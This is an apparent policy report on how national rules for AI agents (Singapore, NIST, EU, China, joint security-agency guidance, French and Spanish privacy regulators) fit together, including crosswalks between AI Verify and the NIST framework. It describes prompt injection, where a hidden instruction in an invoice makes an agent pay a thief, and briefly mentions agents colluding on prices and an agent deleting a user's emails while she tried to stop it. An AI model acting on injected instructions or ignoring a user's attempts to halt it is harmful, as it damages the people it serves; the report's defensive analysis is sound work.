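# Interoperability and mutual recognition among national AI agent governance frameworks

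## What it means for countries' rules on AI agents to fit together

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that plans several steps and acts through tools with limited human direction. A chatbot can explain an overdue bill, but an agent can also open the bill, check it against the order and pay it. Since January 2026, the governments of Singapore, the United States and China have each issued guidance or begun standards work specifically for agents, while the European Union applies its general AI law to them. The companies that build agents sell them in many countries.

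Framework interoperability is the degree to which a company can reuse its work on one country's framework to satisfy another's. Much of that work is agent assurance, which is evidence from tests, audits or documents that an agent and the organisation running it meet stated requirements. CEIMIA's *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a policy brief from an AI centre in Montreal, distinguishes technical interoperability, which means that systems and networks function together, from regulatory interoperability, which means that rules are consistent and overlap across jurisdictions and sectors. Two agents can exchange messages even if their makers are subject to entirely different rules. Regulatory interoperability determines whether a company can use a test report from Singapore to meet requirements in Germany.

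### Why agents strain national rules

The running example is an invented firm in Singapore that sells an invoice-paying agent to customers in the United States, Germany and China. The firm rents its model from an American developer, runs the agent on a cloud company's servers, and connects it to each customer's accounting software and bank through APIs, which let one program call another.

Suppose a customer in Hamburg receives an invoice written by a thief, with a hidden instruction to change the account number. The agent, in Singapore, sends the text to a model in Virginia, gets back a plan, looks up the purchase order, and follows the hidden instruction when it tells a bank in Frankfurt to transfer the money. The model's developer, the firm that supplied the agent and the customer may each have met every rule in their own country. The developer supplied a general-purpose model and had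 no say in how it was used. The firm left the payment limit for the customer to set, and the customer thought it had bought a finished product.

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the country's agent guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which gives making a payment as an example of how agents change their environment and identifies unauthorised or erroneous actions as the risk. According to an analysis at Just Security, the risks extend far beyond national borders because agents act through outside tools.

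Having many suppliers makes the problem worse. In a policy brief for the Montreal research institute Mila, Nugteren cites research on accountability problems created by agents that single-organisation risk frameworks do not cover. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* makes a related point about interactions between agents built and run by different companies.

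An investigator in the Hamburg case would need agent identity and a record of delegation. Agent identity consists of a verifiable identifier and credentials that tie an agent's actions to the agent and to the person or organisation responsible for it. Delegation is the passing of limited authority from a person or organisation to an agent, or from one agent to another. Even if governments agreed on every safety principle, the investigator could still be stuck if one country's identifiers weren't recognised in another.

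Agents are also hard to test. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) judge that many existing evaluation practices are poorly suited to systems that act autonomously over time and interact with their surroundings. For example, a bookkeeping exam will not show whether an agent pays twice when the bank's server fails to respond to the first payment request.

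### The regimes that recur

Singapore's guidance is voluntary. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government launched in January 2026. IMDA and two other agencies published an updated version on 20 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026). Singapore also offers AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with process checks and technical tests under 11 principles.

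The main American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. It has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In February 2026 NIST added a programme for agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out its three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The identity work was still at the stage of design principles in October, when Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on the subject.

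The EU AI Act is binding law, but its heaviest duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*). Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*).

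China combines guidelines, technical standards and filing rules, under which providers register their systems with the authorities. Three authorities issued joint guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Seven national standards followed in June, covering how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and call tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, issued an industry convention on agents, led by a research institute that belongs to the industry ministry (*Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls the Chinese approach top-down and Singapore's bottom-up,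 which is broadly fair, although companies took part in the November convention.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and leaves AI to existing sector regulators. Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 sets national policy and carries no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies legal duties covering "high-impact" and generative AI.

### Terms for checking and accepting, with a kettle

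Most of the vocabulary for describing how countries' rules fit together comes from trade in ordinary goods. Suppose a company makes electric kettles in one country, Northland, and wants to sell them in another, Southland.

A crosswalk is a table that pairs items in one framework with the corresponding items in another, such as Northland's and Southland's clauses on hot handles. It saves the company reading time but doesn't show whether a kettle meets either clause. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements, for example by boiling the kettle dry and measuring the handle's temperature. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a testing or certifying body is competent to do its work. For the kettle, an official inspects the laboratory and its thermometers.

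Equivalence is a judgement about rules. For example, Southland's regulator decides that Northland's kettle standard protects buyers as well as its own does, despite different wording, and lets in kettles that meet it. Mutual recognition is an arrangement under which each party accepts the other's assessment results without repeating the assessment. A Northland laboratory may well test kettles against Southland's standard, in which case Southland keeps its own rules and gives up only the second test. Mutual recognition of laboratories therefore neither requires similar rules nor follows automatically from identical ones.

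A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how a particular product behaves. An auditor would look at how a factory deals with complaints and faulty batches, but a product made there could still have a handle that gets too hot.

Writers on AI use "mutual recognition" loosely. The Chinese guidelines, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for mutual recognition of certification and testing results. The clause does not mention foreign laboratories and seems to mean that testers inside China should accept one another's work. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* calls on governments to work towards mutual recognition of core safety standards, which is closer to equivalence.

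### A scale of four levels

The scale below is original to this report, and no government or standards body uses it. It sorts cases by what a reader can check in public sources.

| Level | What the two countries have | Fact that places a case there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared vocabulary | Common terms with compatible meanings | Published texts on both sides define the term in the same way, or one side adopts the other's definition |
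| 2. Mapped requirements | A crosswalk | The body behind at least one of the frameworks has published a table that pairs their items |
| 3. Comparable evidence | A common method of testing or auditing | Assessors on both sides have used the method, and a reader in either country can compare the results |
| 4. Accepted results | Reliance on an assessment from abroad | A law, agreement or purchasing rule lets a firm skip a check because of a foreign result |

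A case belongs at the highest level it has already reached, so a communiqué promising future mutual recognition does not raise its level. Countries can skip levels; a small state can accept foreign certificates outright without ever publishing a crosswalk. It also matters who accepts. A private customer that accepts a Singapore report in place of its own audit has reached level 4 for that one sale, but its decision does not bind any regulator.

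Costa Rica has called for "minimal viable interoperability", according to a United Nations transcript. This would consist of shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods. Its later goal is mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification.

Even level 1 is harder to reach than it seems, because countries describe agents differently. NIST describes them as AI capable of autonomous actions. The Chinese authorities define them as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. If the Singapore firm's agent keeps no memory from one invoice to the next, it fits NIST's description but arguably not the Chinese definition.

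Terms can also change within one government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses the new term and refers to CAISI, the NIST centre that launched the agent initiative, as CAISSI. Other agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) reported in December in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Anyone who matches American documents to foreign ones by keyword now has to search for both terms.

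### What the invoice agent might have to show

The firm needs no federal certificate to sell to the American customer, but it should expect a long questionnaire. A sensible reply would map its controls to the NIST AI RMF and show who can approve a payment, what the agent logs, and how the firm guards against hidden instructions in invoices. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's agent work to influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions, so a voluntary document could become a condition of sale, probably for banks first. States can also add their own categories, as Colorado did, according to Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability*.

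The AI Act applies to the Singapore firm when it serves its German customer, because the Act covers providers anywhere who place AI on the EU market. Its requirements depend on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts systems into four levels of risk and gives examples of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. Paying a company's own bills is not among them, so the firm would probably not need a conformity assessment under the Act, though it should record why. That might change if it added a feature that scores sole traders for credit. The lighter duty to disclose chatbots may already apply, since an agent that writes to a supplier's staff about a disputed bill closely resembles a chatbot. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that this duty kept its August 2026 start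 date when the high-risk dates moved. In any case, EU data protection law covers the names and bank details in the invoices.

For the Chinese customer, the firm's obligations depend largely on the agent's risk tier. In Geopolitechs' translation of the guidelines, office work is among the lower-risk fields, where companies assess themselves and report information. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the authorities decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and product recalls. In its commentary, Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for a financial risk-control agent than for a general office agent. It is unclear from the guidelines which tier applies to an agent that pays invoices, since it is an office tool that also moves money. In either tier, the firm should be ready to show which decisions the user keeps, which the agent may make alone, and how the firm secures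 the model, the API calls and the add-on tools. The agent may also need an identity under the new national standards, which Cao (2026) compares to an identity card in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*.

The Chinese sale has another problem that no agreement between governments would solve. American developers such as OpenAI do not offer their models in mainland China, so the firm would have to use a different model in the agent, and its Singapore test results would then be for a different product.

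### The case for interoperability and the case against

The most familiar argument for compatible rules is that they reduce costs. If every market requires its own test of the same agent, a firm's costs rise with each market, but the repeated tests don't make the agent safer. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* argues that incoherent rules hurt startups and small firms most, because these firms cannot afford to work through all the rules, and so give large companies an unfair advantage. It adds that shared principles would let users trust an AI application regardless of where it was developed.

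Common standards can also save governments work. United Nations University argues that countries with little regulatory capacity can rely on international technical standards instead of building complex structures of their own. Common standards also require fewer agreements than bilateral deals, which is one reason to prefer them. If every pair among *n* regimes signed a separate agreement, there would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, or 21 for the seven regimes named above. With one common standard and one common arrangement for accepting results, each regime has a single decision to make.

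However, mutual recognition can weaken local protection. A country that accepts a foreign result relies on a laboratory it does not supervise and a test designed for other conditions. An agent that handled a thousand English invoices correctly in Singapore may make mistakes with German ones, or with the fapiao, China's official tax invoice. Firms also have a reason to choose the most lenient laboratory in the arrangement, whose standards then apply in every member country. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, says that interoperability does not mean identical rules and should let systems cross borders without undermining safety or rights. Achieving this takes accreditation, spot checks and the right to suspend a laboratory, all of which also cost money.

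The other worry is that countries will lock in poor rules early. IMDA revised its agent framework four months after publishing it, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties so that the necessary technical standards would be in place first. If evaluation methods fit agents as badly as Munkhbayar and colleagues say, a treaty requiring governments to accept today's tests would commit them to weak ones. Countries also compete over which standards are adopted. In its announcement, NIST wrote of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and the Chinese guidelines call for active participation in international standards, so a common rule may favour whoever wrote it.

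The worry about lock-in applies mostly to level 4. A crosswalk commits nobody, and its publisher can revise it whenever either framework changes. The cost argument is weaker today than its advocates suggest, at least for the invoice agent. The American and German customers' governments are unlikely to require an official test of it, so mutual recognition between those governments and Singapore would not spare the firm a second test. The firm could save time now on questionnaires and documents, which levels 2 and 3 cover. The cost argument is different for a firm whose agent sorts job applications, because from December 2027 the firm will need a conformity assessment to sell in Germany.

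## Do national guidelines for AI agents ask for the same controls?

National guidelines for AI agents mostly recommend the same controls, but they agree less on the details, such as who has to approve a payment or what a test has to show. Singapore's government, six security agencies from five countries, and Spain's data protection authority all recommend that an organisation limit what an agent can reach, manage its identity, have a person approve its riskiest actions, keep records of what it does, and test it before release. France's data protection authority recommends four of these five controls.

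### Singapore's framework and its May revision

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It advises them to assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end users to act responsibly. IMDA kept these four dimensions when it moved from version 1.0 in January to version 1.5 in May, as Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* notes.

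The first dimension starts from a list of risk factors. Five affect how much harm an agent could do: how little error the task tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data, its access to outside systems, the scope of its actions, and how hard those actions are to reverse. Another five affect how likely something is to go wrong: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems, reliance on an outside supplier, and the complexity of the whole system. The invoice agent is risky on most of these factors because it moves money, handles bank details, reads text written by strangers, and cannot easily reverse a transfer.

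IMDA leaves each organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, with no formula for combining the factors and no score at which to stop. In one IMDA case study, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, rated every type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, mainly ones like password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval. It does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

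Version 1.5 drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added a section on what happens when agents interact. Two agents may read the same request differently and work towards different goals. A customer service agent may offer refunds that a revenue protection agent then blocks. Rival firms' pricing agents may settle on higher prices although nobody told them to collude. A company may also create so many agents that it loses track of them, which IMDA calls agent sprawl. IMDA warns that testing each agent separately will not predict all of these problems, and that prediction gets harder when the agents belong to different organisations. The invoice agent would be in that situation if a supplier used its own agent to chase late payments.

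The revision also explains how to choose between structural and prompt-layer controls. The firm's instruction to the agent never to pay more than €5,000 without asking would be a prompt-layer control. It is weak against the thief in the Hamburg case because the model receives both the firm's instruction and the thief's hidden one as text and may follow either. With a structural control, the payment software rejects any transfer above €5,000 that lacks a person's approval, whatever the agent requests. IMDA prefers structural controls for higher-risk actions, but accepts safeguards that rely on a model's judgement where nobody can write a precise rule, as with harmful content.

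Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in another of the case studies, relies heavily on the structural approach. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a credential that lists the records it may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees a salary or an account number.

### The joint guidance and the data protection papers

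Six agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026): the directorate's own cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document carries an Australian government copyright, although people often treat it as American. CISA announced it on 1 May as its own agent guidance (CISA, 2026), so the Australian and American guidance is the same document.

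The six agencies are more cautious than IMDA. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read literally, rules out the invoice agent. One of their scenarios describes a similar agent, a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. IMDA, by contrast, presents Terminal 3's payroll agent as an example of good practice.

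The agencies aren't entirely consistent about limiting agents to low-risk tasks. In the same document, they explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which an agent under that limit would never take. They conclude by recommending that organizations deploy agents in stages, beginning with low-risk tasks, so they probably mean the limit as a starting point.

Data protection authorities start from the people whose information an agent handles. In January 2026 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published what it called its early thoughts. It did not intend them as guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, and Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the ICO did not set out detailed measures for reducing the risks. A month later, Spain's authority, the AEPD, went much further with the 71-page *Agentic Artificial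 Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which lists many measures an organisation could adopt. France's authority, the CNIL, and a government advisory council, CIANum, produced a shorter and more exploratory note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026).

### Five controls side by side

The table omits the ICO because it did not prescribe controls in detail.

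| Control | IMDA, version 1.5 | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | CNIL and CIANum | AEPD (title of the measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access to tools | Minimum tools and data for the task (2.1.2) | Minimum privileges, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions (pp. 15, 23) | Isolated environment, with access only to what is strictly necessary (IV.b, p. 14) | Limitation of accessible services (VII.E, p. 61) |
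| Unique identity for each agent | Unique, cryptographically verifiable, and linked to a supervising agent, a user or a department (2.1.2) | Own keys or certificates, and an entry in a trusted registry (p. 15) | No request for one | Identity, authentication, and privilege management (VII.F, p. 66) |
| Human approval before irreversible actions | Yes, and before high-stakes or unusual ones (2.2.2) | Yes, where an error would be costly (p. 22) | Possible requirement, depending on the risk (IV.b, pp. 14–15) | Criteria and checkpoints for human intervention (VII.E, p. 62) |
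| Logging | Yes, in logs that nobody can delete (2.3.3) | Yes, including the agent's internal reasoning (pp. 17, 21) | Full trace of each task, for the user (IV.a, p. 13) | Traceability (VII.F, p. 64) |
| Testing before release | Entire workflow, with agents alone and together (2.3.2) | Tests at several levels of autonomy, and simulated attacks (pp. 16–17) | Robustness tests (IV.b, p. 14) | Verification and validation test (VII.F, p. 65) |

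The clear gap is in the French note, where CNIL and CIANum do not ask for agents to have a unique or verifiable identity. They do want users to be able to see which agents took part in a task, which requires some way of telling agents apart.

Even where two guidelines both call for agent identity, they would not help the investigator in the Hamburg case equally. IMDA wants the identity to lead back to someone accountable, and wants the record to show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Its guidance would therefore do more to show whose authority the real agent was using. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, and want any agent missing from the registry to be refused, which would do more to stop a thief from impersonating the agent. Both describe a registry that one organisation runs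 for its own agents, so a bank in Frankfurt could not look up the Singapore firm's agent in its own registry.

Least privilege also has two meanings. To a security agency, an agent has too much access if an attacker could use that access to do damage. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the French and Spanish authorities enforce, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. If an invoice agent can read five years of archived invoices but can't change them, it might satisfy a security reviewer, but a data protection officer would still ask why it needs to read them.

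The five countries behind the joint guidance use one text, so on the four-level scale they share at least a vocabulary. Singapore's description of agents is compatible with that text, although IMDA says there is no consensus on a definition. IMDA provides no crosswalk to the joint guidance or the NIST AI RMF, so firms have to match the documents themselves.

### Who approves, and what counts as high-stakes

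IMDA asks organisations to decide which actions need approval and lets users add conditions, such as a spending limit. It wants reviewers who know the subject. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, because a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is probably not reading the requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. For moderate-stakes actions, they accept approval by several agents with no person involved. High-stakes actions need both the agents' consensus and a person's approval. CNIL and CIANum suggest letting the user choose which actions to approve. The AEPD's measures include the "four eyes" principle, which ordinarily means that a second person must sign off.

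A single clerk in Hamburg who approves a large transfer could satisfy IMDA's guidance. That approval would not be enough under the joint guidance, which also calls for agreement among agents, or under a four-eyes rule, which requires a second person to approve.

Article 22 of the GDPR adds a separate test. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. CNIL and CIANum cite the EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores for the view that human involvement must be real and must influence the outcome, so approval given as a formality does not take a decision outside Article 22. An agent that pays a company's bill will rarely raise the issue, but one that cuts off a sole trader on suspicion of fraud might. Human review would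 then protect the trader as well as the customer.

The texts also differ on which actions count as high-stakes. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval (2.2.2), but elsewhere it describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount (1.1.3). The joint guidance gives examples from computer security, such as system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. CNIL and CIANum would grade actions partly by the type of data involved, so reading a health record could require approval, whereas Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without it. A €40 payment to a regular supplier might or might not need approval in Singapore, and the joint guidance doesn't resolve the question.

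### Logs and tests that don't transfer

The texts come closest to contradicting each other on logging. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want comprehensive records of prompts, tool calls, internal reasoning and actions, but recommend storage-efficient methods to manage the volume. IMDA wants organisations to preserve failed runs so that nobody can delete them. CNIL and CIANum also want a complete trace, but for the user, who should be able to see which data, agents and outside services a task involved, and in what order.

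However, the GDPR limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, and the invoice agent's logs would contain names and bank details. The AEPD's measures include strict retention periods and a selective no-log policy alongside traceability. A firm that kept every log indefinitely to satisfy a security auditor could breach the GDPR in Germany. It could avoid the conflict by replacing personal details in the log with codes and deleting the key after a set period. It would have to plan for this before the first sale, since personal details are hard to remove later from a log that nobody can alter.

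The texts agree on testing only because they specify so little that anyone could measure. IMDA, whose advice is the most concrete, tells organisations to check whether the agent completes the task, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order and copes with errors, and to repeat the tests with varied data. In one case study, the consultancy Knovel tested whether a property company's agent leaked restricted information. It used seven accounts with different access rights, asked increasingly indirect questions from each restricted account, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

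The test is sensible, but IMDA does not say how many conversations are enough or what leak rate is acceptable. The six agencies and the French authors set no pass mark either. The agencies concede that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". The invoice firm could truthfully tell customers in three countries that it had tested its agent, but this would not tell them how often the agent pays the wrong account.

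### Whether anyone has to comply, and who answers for mistakes

None of these papers creates a legal duty by itself. IMDA's framework makes recommendations, and the joint guidance ends by disclaiming liability to anyone who relies on it. The French and Spanish papers are also advisory, but they interpret the GDPR, which binds companies. In Britain, the UK GDPR applies whatever the status of the ICO's early thoughts. A firm that skips IMDA's advice on limiting data access breaks no rule in the framework, but if it skips the equivalent French advice, it may be breaking the GDPR.

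Even within the EU, a French reading of the GDPR does not bind the regulator in Hamburg. CNIL and CIANum suggest that the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, should write recommendations on agents. When CNIL and CIANum published their paper in July, the Board and the European Commission were drafting guidelines, due by the end of 2026, on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. China's May guidelines go further than any of these papers because they include filing duties and recalls.

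The texts assign responsibility differently. IMDA holds accountable both the organisation that deploys the agent and the people who oversee the agent. It divides responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security teams and users, and advises settling the rest in contracts with suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility clearly but mostly let them decide how.

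Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor does the work on the controller's behalf. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the AEPD considers that these roles need specific analysis when an agent uses outside services or is itself a service supplied by another company. Turner reports that, in the ICO's view, companies that adopt agents have data protection responsibilities, as do those that develop them.

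For the invoice agent, the German customer would probably be the controller and the Singapore firm its processor, which is close to IMDA's split between deployer and system provider. The roles no longer match if the firm reuses customers' invoices to improve its agent. It would then probably become a controller for that purpose, with duties towards people it has never dealt with, while under Singapore's framework it would still be a contracted supplier.

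The GDPR also does not settle who pays when the agent sends money to a thief. CNIL and CIANum describe the chain of civil liability as unclear. The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, so in France an injured party must rely on ordinary rules about fault, contracts and defective products.

### Why the lists look alike

One explanation for the overlap is that the same people wrote the texts, or that different people read the same material. Five countries, including Britain, share one document, and Britain is counted again through a separate text from the ICO. IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate both list the 2026 top ten risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security flaws. IMDA also lists Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without supervision should not combine untrusted input, private data and the power to act on the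 outside world. The AEPD has a section called "Rule of 2", which is probably the same idea.

Regulators also follow one another's work. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* describes the Spanish guidance as following a similar British analysis, and Inside Global Tech reports that the CNIL connected its note to its work with other G7 data protection authorities. Companies that sell agents also contributed. IMDA thanks Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, among other firms, for feedback and case studies, and they wrote much of the material on its reading list. If these influences are the main reason the guidelines agree, counting countries overstates the agreement, because many of the recommendations repeat the same opinion.

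The counterargument is that regulators with different jobs reached the same controls because agents fail in the same ways everywhere. Security agencies worry about attackers, privacy authorities worry about excessive data collection, and IMDA wants companies to adopt agents with confidence. Google and Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. An agent helping with applications for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need. In another test, an agent sometimes followed a hostile chatbot's instruction to visit an arbitrary web address. These tests gave Singapore its own evidence that such agents should have limited access. IMDA published version 1.5 less than three weeks after the joint guidance came out, and the list of further resources in version 1.5 does not include that guidance.

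France's CNIL and CIANum describe an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails while she struggled to stop it remotely, and they recommend an emergency stop button. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and IMDA also wrote a case study on deploying it safely. Regulators may see the same failures partly because they are watching the same few products.

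Ordinary company practice explains more of the overlap than either of these. The five controls are older than language models. Companies have long given their staff limited access, personal logins and spending limits, kept audit trails, and tested software before release. The six agencies tell organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and IMDA presents agent identity as an extension of the systems that already track people. This might also explain the French gap, since a privacy regulator routinely deals with limits on data, records of processing and human review, but not with issuing credentials to software.

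Old controls can still be useful for agents. A prompt injection, for example, does less damage if the agent can't access a bank account. But agreement on practices that every security department already followed is weak evidence that one country would trust another's checks on an agent. Agreement on questions that agents have made harder would be better evidence, such as how many test runs are enough and when one agent may approve another's payment. The six agencies have partly answered the payment question, but nobody has specified how many test runs are enough.

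## Singapore's crosswalks to the US NIST framework

Two published crosswalks, from October 2023 and May 2025, connect AI Verify with NIST's framework. They save the invoice firm some searching when an American customer asks about its controls in NIST's terms. But neither deals specifically with agents. In some rows of the 2025 table, a company could also complete the Singapore item without doing what NIST suggests.

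### How to make a crosswalk and use one

Anyone making a crosswalk must first choose an edition of each framework and decide how much detail to compare them in. NIST divides the AI RMF's four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 112 numbered items under its 11 principles. Each item lists a process to follow and the evidence a company should keep, with boxes for "Yes", "No" and "N/A" and space for an explanation.

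The maker then takes each item in one framework, looks for every item in the other on the same matter, and records the pairs. A careful maker also notes whether the paired items have the same requirements, one is broader, or they only overlap, and leaves the row blank if nothing fits. Theexercise must then be repeated in the other direction, because a broad rule can fully cover a narrow one but not the reverse. Both Singapore tables run only from NIST to AI Verify, and neither shows how closely the items match.

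To use the 2025 table, the invoice firm would first complete the AI Verify checks. It can do this in a tool that also generates a summary report, according to the web page *AI Verify Testing Framework* from AI Verify Foundation, which oversees the framework. The American customer might then ask about GV-1.7-001, NIST's code for the first suggested action under Govern 1.7. The firm would find the code in the table, see Accountability 9.4.1 beside it, and retrieve the shutdown manual it wrote for AI Verify. It would still have to read both texts to know whether the manual answers the question.

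### The 2023 table is broad and out of date

IMDA and NIST made the first crosswalk under a partnership between the two governments, according to *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, a post by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. They compared the frameworks down to individual AI Verify items but did not try to match them one to one, because NIST's framework is for managing risk and AI Verify is for testing.

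The published table is much coarser than that. NIST (2023) has one row for each of the 19 categories, and many rows point to whole blocks of AI Verify. The row for Measure 2, on evaluating systems for trustworthy characteristics, points to items under all 11 principles, so a company learns little from it except that AI Verify is relevant.

IMDA and NIST also left AI Verify's technical tests out of the mapping, because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to map them to. FPF argues that the tests can still help a company apply the framework, for instance by using AI Verify's explainability test for Measure 2.9, where NIST suggests explaining a system by several methods. That is reasonable, but AI Verify's tests have no pass mark, so the customer would have to decide for itself whether a result was good enough.

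The table is also out of date. It uses AI Verify's 2023 numbering, and IMDA has since reorganised the framework. For Govern 6, the category on suppliers, the table points to Accountability 9.5, which in the current edition covers internal roles and incident management. Suppliers are now under 9.7. Several rows point to a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations", which no longer exists. NIST's website labels an old crosswalk to an international risk standard as superseded, but this one has no such label.

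### Four rows of the 2025 table

In 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a supplement to the AI RMF that suggests actions for systems that generate text, images and other content. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) pairs those actions with AI Verify items. NIST's website credits this table to IMDA alone and the 2023 table to NIST.

The table contains only codes, so a reader has to look up the text in both frameworks. The four rows below are relevant to the invoice agent.

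| NIST action | What NIST suggests | AI Verify item | What IMDA asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-4.2-004 | Record cases where people or other systems override the AI, and check whether content provenance was the cause | Human agency and oversight 10.3.2 | Consider sending cases to a person when the model is very unsure, and monitor overrides |
| GV-1.7-001 | Have protocols for deactivating the system when necessary | Accountability 9.4.1 | A deactivation manual and a plan for telling those affected |
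| MS-2.7-007 | Attack the system to see how it resists misuse, prompt injection and other attacks | Safety 4.1.1 | Benchmarks and simulated attacks that look for harms such as toxic output |
| GV-3.2-001 | Have policies for independent evaluations, in proportion to the risk | Accountability 9.1.1 | A policy on acceptable use, user needs, recourse and violations |

The override row is a close match. If a clerk at the American customer blocks a payment that the agent proposed, a log of the event could be used for both frameworks. The firm would only need to add NIST's question about content provenance (where content came from and who has changed it), which for this agent would mean checking whether the clerk had spotted a forged invoice. A company that started from NIST's action would have slightly more to add, because IMDA also suggests passing uncertain cases to a person.

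The shutdown row also matches, at least on paper. A company with IMDA's manual has a deactivation protocol, although NIST's protocol alone would not supply IMDA's communications plan. Neither item sets a time limit, and switching off the model would not necessarily cancel transfers already waiting at the bank or revoke the agent's login. An agent needs a faster and broader shutdown than a chatbot, but a company could satisfy both items without one.

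The prompt injection row is only a partial match, and it matters most in the Hamburg case, where the thief hid an instruction in an invoice. NIST names prompt injection as an attack to test for, while IMDA asks for testing against "possible harms", with hallucination and toxicity as examples. The firm could therefore satisfy the Singapore item by testing whether its agent writes abusive emails, without ever testing it on an invoice with a hidden instruction. AI Verify has a closer item in Robustness 6.6, on attacks against live systems, but the crosswalk doesn't use it.

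The items paired in the crosswalk's row on independent evaluation don't match. Accountability 9.1.1 doesn't require an independent evaluator, so a company could complete it with a well-written policy and no outside check. Human agency and oversight 10.1.1 would be a better match because it specifies reviewers who are separate from the people training and deploying the model, though they could still come from the same company.

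Four rows, chosen for their relevance to agents, show that a filled row can mean anything from nearly identical wording to a shared general topic, and a reader who sees only the codes can't tell which. These four rows can't be used to estimate an error rate for the other 208.

### One item for nineteen actions

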